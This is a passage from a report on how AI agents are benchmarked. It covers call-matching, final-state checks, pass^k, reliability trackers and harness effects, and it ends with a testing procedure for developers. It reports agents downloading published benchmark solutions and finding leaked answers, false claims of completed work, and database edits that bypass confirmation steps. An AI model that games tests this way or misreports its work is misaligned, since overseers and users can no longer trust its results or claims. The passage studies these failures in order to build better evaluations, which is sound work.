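The newest scores come from different versions of the test. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading, and OpenAI used only the tasks that work offline. Lu and colleagues left out three of the 108 public tasks and stopped each run after 300 steps, while the leaderboard normally allows 500. The general improvement is clear, but a difference of a few points between rows may come from differences in setup.

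Agents are also getting faster. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation of response times, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, 47% less than GPT-5.6 Sol.

CUAWright, the harness in two of the rows, gives the model a terminal as its only interface. The model can edit files, write small programs and control a browser through code. It can also request a screenshot or send a mouse click, but only through a command. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed 29 of 105 tasks, about the same rate as with the official harness, although its partial score rose by 5.2 points. The cost per task fell from $13.90 to $4.37, partly because OpenAI had lowered its prices. At the old prices, it would have been about $5.70.

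Many of the remaining failures were near misses. In 19% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's output looked right but wasn't precise enough, and in 10.5% it put the right content in the wrong place. These errors lower the partial score only a little but prevent full completion.

### Does a terminal work better than a screen?

Lu and colleagues sorted GPT-5.6 Sol's 105 runs by whether the model had sent any mouse or keyboard input:

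| Type of run | Fully completed | Partial score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal only | 10 of 30 (33.3%) | 71.9 |
| Terminal and screen input | 19 of 75 (25.3%) | 66.3 |

They report that terminal-only tasks went significantly better. But they sorted the runs into groups afterwards, so the two groups contain different tasks. Setting up a software package needs no clicks, unlike a puzzle that requires dragging pieces. The model may also have turned to the mouse only after its commands failed, which would put difficult tasks in the mouse group. The difference in full completion is also small. At the mouse group's rate, the terminal-only runs would have completed between seven and eight tasks instead of ten, a difference that could easily be chance.

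A fair comparison has the agent attempt the same tasks both ways. Lu and colleagues came closer to this when they told GPT-5.6 Sol not to change files through commands, so it had to use the applications. The share of tasks it fully completed fell from 27.6% to 15.5%, and its partial score fell from 67.9% to 55.5%. This is much better evidence that direct access to files helps. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the screen, because the instruction also kept the model from saving notes and writing its own programs, which it had done in 89 of the 105 tasks.

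Zhou and colleagues gave both kinds of agent the same tasks, and the screen agents did better until the skills supplied to the command-line agents were repaired. The command-line agents had to use these skills, whereas CUAWright lets the model write whatever code it needs. The two results are compatible because a terminal helps when the agent can reach the data it needs, but a restricted set of commands can work less well than controlling the screen.

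Direct access also makes some mistakes more serious. An application may ask for confirmation before it deletes a record, but a command that edits its database can bypass that step. Lu and colleagues warn that such changes can be irreversible, and they leave automatic rollback and other safeguards to future work. Until a harness has these safeguards, running the agent on a copy of the data is safer.

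## How is reliability measured, and what do the scores miss?

A test of an agent needs tasks, a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded, and enough attempts to separate skill from luck. The rule can compare the agent's tool calls with reference calls, check what the calls changed, or score the full trajectory. Each method passes some bad attempts and fails some good ones.

### Comparing calls with a reference call

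The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which supplied the tasks for several experiments above, mostly checks models' calls against reference calls. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that splits a call into parts, such as the function name and the arguments, and compares them with the reference. No tool has to run, so the method works for thousands of functions. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) gives an example in which the model has several functions to choose from and the reference is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=1/6)`. A model fails if it picks another function or writes `k=6`.

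In other tasks, the right response is to call no tools. One is a question about traffic laws in Texas, with only loosely related tools available. A model trained for *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) called `lawsuit_search`. This was one of 17 needless calls it made on 240 such tasks.

The comparison can reject calls that would have worked. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) found in *Switchcraft* that BFCL's program compares lists item by item, so it rejects the right email addresses if they are in a different order. It also rejects calls that leave out an argument whose default value is already correct, and some dates in a different format. With their corrected program, GPT-5.3-chat's score on BFCL's single-turn tasks rose from 84.1% to 86.7%. On Glaive, a different set of tool-calling tasks, the same correction raised its score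 from 44.0% to 88.5%. A developer who uses BFCL's program to test other tools may therefore mostly be measuring formatting differences. The corrected program could let a wrong value through, because it accepts longer texts that a small language model rates as similar enough to the expected answer.

A matching call also doesn't show what the agent does next. The agent could ignore the result, which ToolFailBench counts as a separate error, or stop before the next step. BFCL's multi-turn tasks cover more of this because the calls run in simulated environments. According to *Think Before You Act* (2026), BFCL has 800 of these tasks, and an agent solves one only if the state and the response are right at the end of every turn.

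### Checking the final state

τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in June 2024, checks what the agent changed. A language model plays a customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the state that a correct run would leave, and in some tasks also checks whether the agent told the customer certain facts. The agent can reach that state in any order and by any route. In the telecom tasks of its successor, τ²-bench, the customer can act too. The agent can reset a setting on the account, for example, but only the customer can restart the phone.

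Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* shows why the state matters with the example of a traveler who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and reports that it has added the request. The conversation looks successful, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty.

A test that checks only the final state can pass an agent that does nothing. In many τ-bench tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that ends the conversation immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that prints all the data does slightly better, at 40% and 9.6%, because its output includes any short answer the program looks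 for. Repeating the test doesn't expose the do-nothing agent, because it passes the same tasks every time.

The check also fails agents that did the right thing. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists known faults in 24 of the 50. In some, the answer key contains the wrong passenger details. In others, the request refers to dates that have already passed. In others still, the answer key requires the agent to cancel a flight that the policy says it can't cancel, so the agent can pass only by breaking the policy.

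Even with correct answer keys, a pass-or-fail score doesn't show how bad a failure was. An agent that stops and asks for help gets the same zero as one that refunds the wrong customer.

### Judging the trajectory

A program or a model can instead examine the full record of a run. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge in this way to find τ-bench runs that broke the rules but left the right final database. But confident wording can mislead a judge that only reads, as it misled the five models Advani used to look for false completions.

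Fixed rules can have the same weakness. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited their own benchmark, in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits the rest. The scoring program checked the format of the submission and the agent's account of its work, but never compared the records with the correct ones:

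| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct records with an orderly report | 0.987 |
| Invented records with an orderly report | 0.987 |
| No records, but an orderly report and log | 0.648 |

An agent lost 0.398 points when its records were correct but its report contradicted them, so it would still have scored higher than an agent that reported honestly but kept poor records.

Model judges can also help find faults in a benchmark. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the transcript, policy and answer key for failed τ-bench runs. They attributed a failure to the benchmark if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably satisfied the customer, and a fault in the task was the best explanation.

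These methods can all miss an agent that looked up the answer. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three such leaks in its tests on GAIA, a set of questions that often require web browsing. The agent had access to a file containing the correct answer, folder names revealed which benchmark it was taking, and it often went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The researchers have since closed all three leaks. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a comparison of coding agents, Liu and Han (2026) discarded their early runs because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published solution in 71% of them.

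### Scores near the ceiling

These results come from Agarwal and colleagues, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* and Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the announcement of a new version in March 2026:

| Test | Model | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn tasks, corrected program | GPT-5.3-chat | 86.7 |
| BFCL, multi-turn tasks, share of turns | GPT-5.4 | 77.3 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3 |
| τ³-Bench, banking | GPT-5.2 | about 25 |

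All four models have successors, so the table shows how much room for improvement the tests had left in the first half of 2026 rather than what the best models can do now. A better model could hardly score higher on the 114 telecom tasks, because 99.3% already means less than one failure per run on average. The banking tasks left plenty of room. The agent has to search 698 documents for the right procedure and then carry it out, and even when it had the right documents, the success rate was only 40%. Scores on OSWorld 2.0, which has long desktop tasks, are also far from the maximum.

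Even a perfect agent may score below 100% on a test that compares its calls with reference calls. For 14.3% of the requests in Agarwal and colleagues' mix of five benchmarks, none of the eight models was marked correct. Some of these requests are probably hard, but others may have faulty references. The researchers had to correct 27% of the entries in one of the five benchmarks before using it.

Fixing a benchmark's tasks can change scores as much as a new model does. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, published a version that fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, and the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%. A later version dropped every task that all the latest models solved five times out of five.

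### At least one success, or all of them

A single run of each task gives an average success rate, but not how often an agent would succeed at the same task again. Two measures answer different versions of that question. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent runs a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

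pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The second formula is simply the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded.

Suppose an agent moves a meeting correctly in 6 of 8 runs, a success rate of 75%. Only two runs failed, so every group of four runs includes at least one success, and the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. Of the 70 possible groups of four, 15 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give 32%, but with so few runs, this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average.

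Pass@k is the right measure when someone can pick out a successful attempt, for example by running a program's tests. An agent handling a customer's refund gets only one attempt, so pass^k matters more for that kind of work.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent that always solves three quarters of its tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 75%, while one that has a 75% chance of solving each task on any attempt has a pass^4 of 32%. The first agent is much easier to work with, because its developer can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person.

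Real agents fall between the two. Sierra reported in 2024 that agents based on models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than half of τ-bench's tasks, and about 25% when they had to solve each task eight times in a row. If they had solved each task half the time, the second figure would have been 0.4%. Much of their success must have come from tasks they solved nearly every time.

Results vary even on single tool calls. Agarwal and colleagues ran an earlier group of models 20 times on the same requests. Each model was right in some runs and wrong in others on 10 to 22% of the requests, and its results on the rest never changed.

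### What 98% per step adds up to

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time seems reliable. Over 30 steps, though, its chance of making no mistake is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

This is often given as the reason long tasks fail, but it predicts task success only if mistakes are independent and any single mistake makes the task fail.

Mistakes aren't independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets 96% of the steps right on the other half. Its average is still 98% per step, but it completes all the easy tasks and 29% of the hard ones without a mistake, or about 65% overall. One mistake can also cause several others in the same task, which lowers average step accuracy without making more tasks fail.

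Not every mistake makes a task fail, either. An unnecessary search wastes time but changes nothing, and an agent can correct a call that returns an error. If it repaired half of its mistakes, the 55% would rise to 74%. Recovery is common. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, 12 to 45% of successful turns included a failed call, depending on the model.

Other effects make long tasks harder than the formula predicts. Albayaydh and colleagues cite tests of web agents that solved 40 to 50% of short tasks but less than 10% of the same tasks after a long history of earlier interactions. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. Step accuracy can therefore fall as the history grows. Tests that supply a correct history before each call can't measure this decline.

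Scoring each turn separately can overstate how often an agent completes a task. GPT-5.4's 77.3% on BFCL is the share of turns it got right, but an official multi-turn task requires every turn to be right. The 200 basic tasks contain 745 turns, or about 3.7 each. If turns failed independently, 77.3% per turn would mean that the model solved only about 38% of the tasks. The true figure is probably higher because failures cluster in the hard tasks, but a developer would have to run whole tasks to find it, since it can't be calculated from the share of turns.

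### The Princeton reliability tracker

Princeton's tracker covers more than repeated success. It ran 15 agents on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, and scores them with twelve metrics in four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions in a similar order, and similar costs |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates tasks it will solve from those it won't |
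| Robustness | Whether it copes with tool faults, changes in its environment and reworded instructions |
| Safety | Whether it keeps to the rules, and how much harm its violations do |

The overall score in the tracker's table matches the average of the first three scores, so an agent could break rules more often without dropping in the ranking.

The main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of new models, while reliability improved only a little. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled technical faults well, but they differed widely in how much rewording the instructions affected them.

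The way Princeton measures consistency explains part of the gap between accuracy and consistency. For a task that an agent solves in a share p of its runs, the consistency of the outcome is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Consistency on a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now solves it in half of its runs has improved, but its consistency has dropped from 1 to 0. The least accurate agent in the tracker solves 16.7% of the tasks and has an overall consistency of 0.72, while the most accurate solves 80.0% and has 0.77. The two are about equally consistent, but consistent failure doesn't help a user. Pass^k avoids this problem because failures never raise the score.

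This formula corrects an earlier version that gave a consistency of zero to any task whose runs didn't all end the same way. A task with four successes in five runs used to score 0 and now scores 0.36. Readers of the preprint noticed the mistake. Older consistency figures from the tracker aren't comparable with the new ones.

Princeton also scored the agents on only the 26 airline tasks without known faults, and safety and predictability scores improved for almost every agent. An agent that correctly follows the policy looks overconfident and disobedient when the answer key is wrong, so some of the apparent unreliability came from grading errors. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

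### Reworded tasks and injected faults

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines three kinds of stress in one test. The agent runs each task more than once, receives it in different words, and works with tools that sometimes time out, reject requests or return incomplete data. A program checks the final state, so a reworded request for a meeting must still produce the same calendar entry.

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 96.9% of tasks twice in a row with the original wording and no faults. Rewording, distracting details and mid-request corrections lowered the success rate to 88.1%, and combining rewording with faults gave the lowest figure, 84.0%. Timeouts alone had little effect, with a 98.8% success rate. Refusals for sending too many requests had a larger effect, with a 93.8% success rate, because agents sometimes gave up instead of waiting.

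The biggest drops in Gupta's published results are about 13 percentage points, which means single-run scores overstate reliability by 15 to 17%, not the 20 to 40% Gupta claims. The study is also small, with 20 tasks, two runs of each and two models that are now old. Some figures don't fit the stated design. For example, a success rate of 87.5% is impossible with five tasks in each field, run twice in each of three wordings. The combination of stresses is worth copying, but the numbers are a poor guide to how far a current agent's score will fall. ToolRobustBench is better evidence on faults, because it covers newer models and separates the stages of a call.

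### How much the harness changes the score

A published score measures a model and its harness together, and the harness can make a large difference. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. But scores also vary between identical runs. Liu and Han cite ten such runs on SWE-bench Verified, a similar benchmark, whose scores differed by up to 6 points. A fair comparison therefore has to show that changing the harness affects the score more than rerunning the same one does.

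Liu and Han made that comparison. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, and repeated runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, they counted how many tasks went from success to failure or the reverse:

| What changed between two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
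| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

No harness was best for every model. On the larger set of 445 easier tasks, the results ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 points fewer of the easier tasks than the other two harnesses. The likely cause is the length limit on replies. When a reply reaches the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended with a cut-off reply, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 of 146 runs, though this could be chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Results for one model are therefore weak evidence of how the harnesses compare on another.

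The harness often had a larger effect on cost than on success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, but Liu and Han detected no increase in the number of tasks solved. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a similar pattern in runs with three models and three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%, but Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

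These results come mainly from coding, where a strong model can do most of the work with just a command line. Harnesses may matter more elsewhere. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agree across harnesses, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on the web-browsing benchmark OnlineMind2Web, although the second estimate is very uncertain.

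Very large gaps between harnesses often come from simple setup problems. In one study that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In Princeton's tests on GAIA, a missing software import made the agent fail every task with an Excel file.

A harness can also do so much of the task that the score no longer depends on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' trade-data benchmark, the original harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the models had to make these decisions themselves and the scoring program compared their records with the correct ones, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974 out of 1 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0. Correcting only the scoring program would not have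 separated the models, because the harness would still have made those decisions for all of them.

A harness that retries reliably is an advantage in a product, so someone choosing a complete agent should include the harness in the test. Anyone who plans to use the model in a different harness needs to test it there.

### Testing one's own agent

A public score can't show how an agent will do with a particular company's tools and rules. A developer can test that with a few dozen tasks. For the calendar assistant, the procedure could be:

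1. **Write tasks with a known end state.** Include requests that need no tool, such as "thanks" or a question the conversation has already answered, and requests that no available tool can fulfil. Add some in which the right response is to ask or refuse.
2. **Check the real state after each run.** Start every run from a fresh copy of the calendar and mailbox, then compare them with the expected result. Check that unrelated meetings haven't changed and that nobody received the email twice. Compare the agent's closing message with the state to count false completions.
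3. **Test the test.** Run a script that does nothing, and another that calls a tool on every request. If either passes a task that requires real work or judgement, fix the check. Make sure the agent can't reach the expected answers.
4. **Run every task several times.** Eight runs are enough to estimate pass^4. Report it next to the average, and list the tasks that sometimes fail. A clean record on a few runs proves little: an agent that fails 9.5% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting through 30 independent runs without a failure.
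5. **Reword the requests and inject faults.** Let a search time out, return an incomplete list, and let `send_email` succeed without returning a confirmation. In the last case, the main thing to check is whether the participants get a second email.
6. **Count errors separately for each decision.** An overall success rate doesn't show what to fix. *PluginEval* (2026), for example, distinguishes missed tools, wrong arguments and needless calls, and counts a request as solved only if every required call is right.
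7. **Read the failures.** Look for the earliest mistake in each failed run, and consider whether the task or the answer key is at fault.

For the sixth step, each decision needs its own denominator:

| Decision | Share of what | Errors to count |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | Requests that need a tool, and separately those that don't | Tool skipping; over-calling |
| Which tool to call | Steps at which the agent made a needed call | A wrong or invented tool |
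| What arguments to give | Calls to the right tool | Wrong, missing or invented values |
| Whether to stop | Complete runs | Stopping with work left; continuing after the work is done; not asking when necessary |

If the agent names the right tool in 95 of 100 needed calls and gets the arguments right in 76 of those 95, its argument accuracy is 80%. Dividing by all 100 calls would count five tool-choice errors as argument errors. The developer should count false completions separately, as a share of all claims of success.

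After changing a prompt, a tool definition or the harness, the developer should rerun both the old and new versions. Liu and Han estimate that running 45 hard tasks once per version would reveal a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a developer could detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. If a smaller set shows an improvement of two or three tasks, the developer should repeat the test before deciding whether to release the change.
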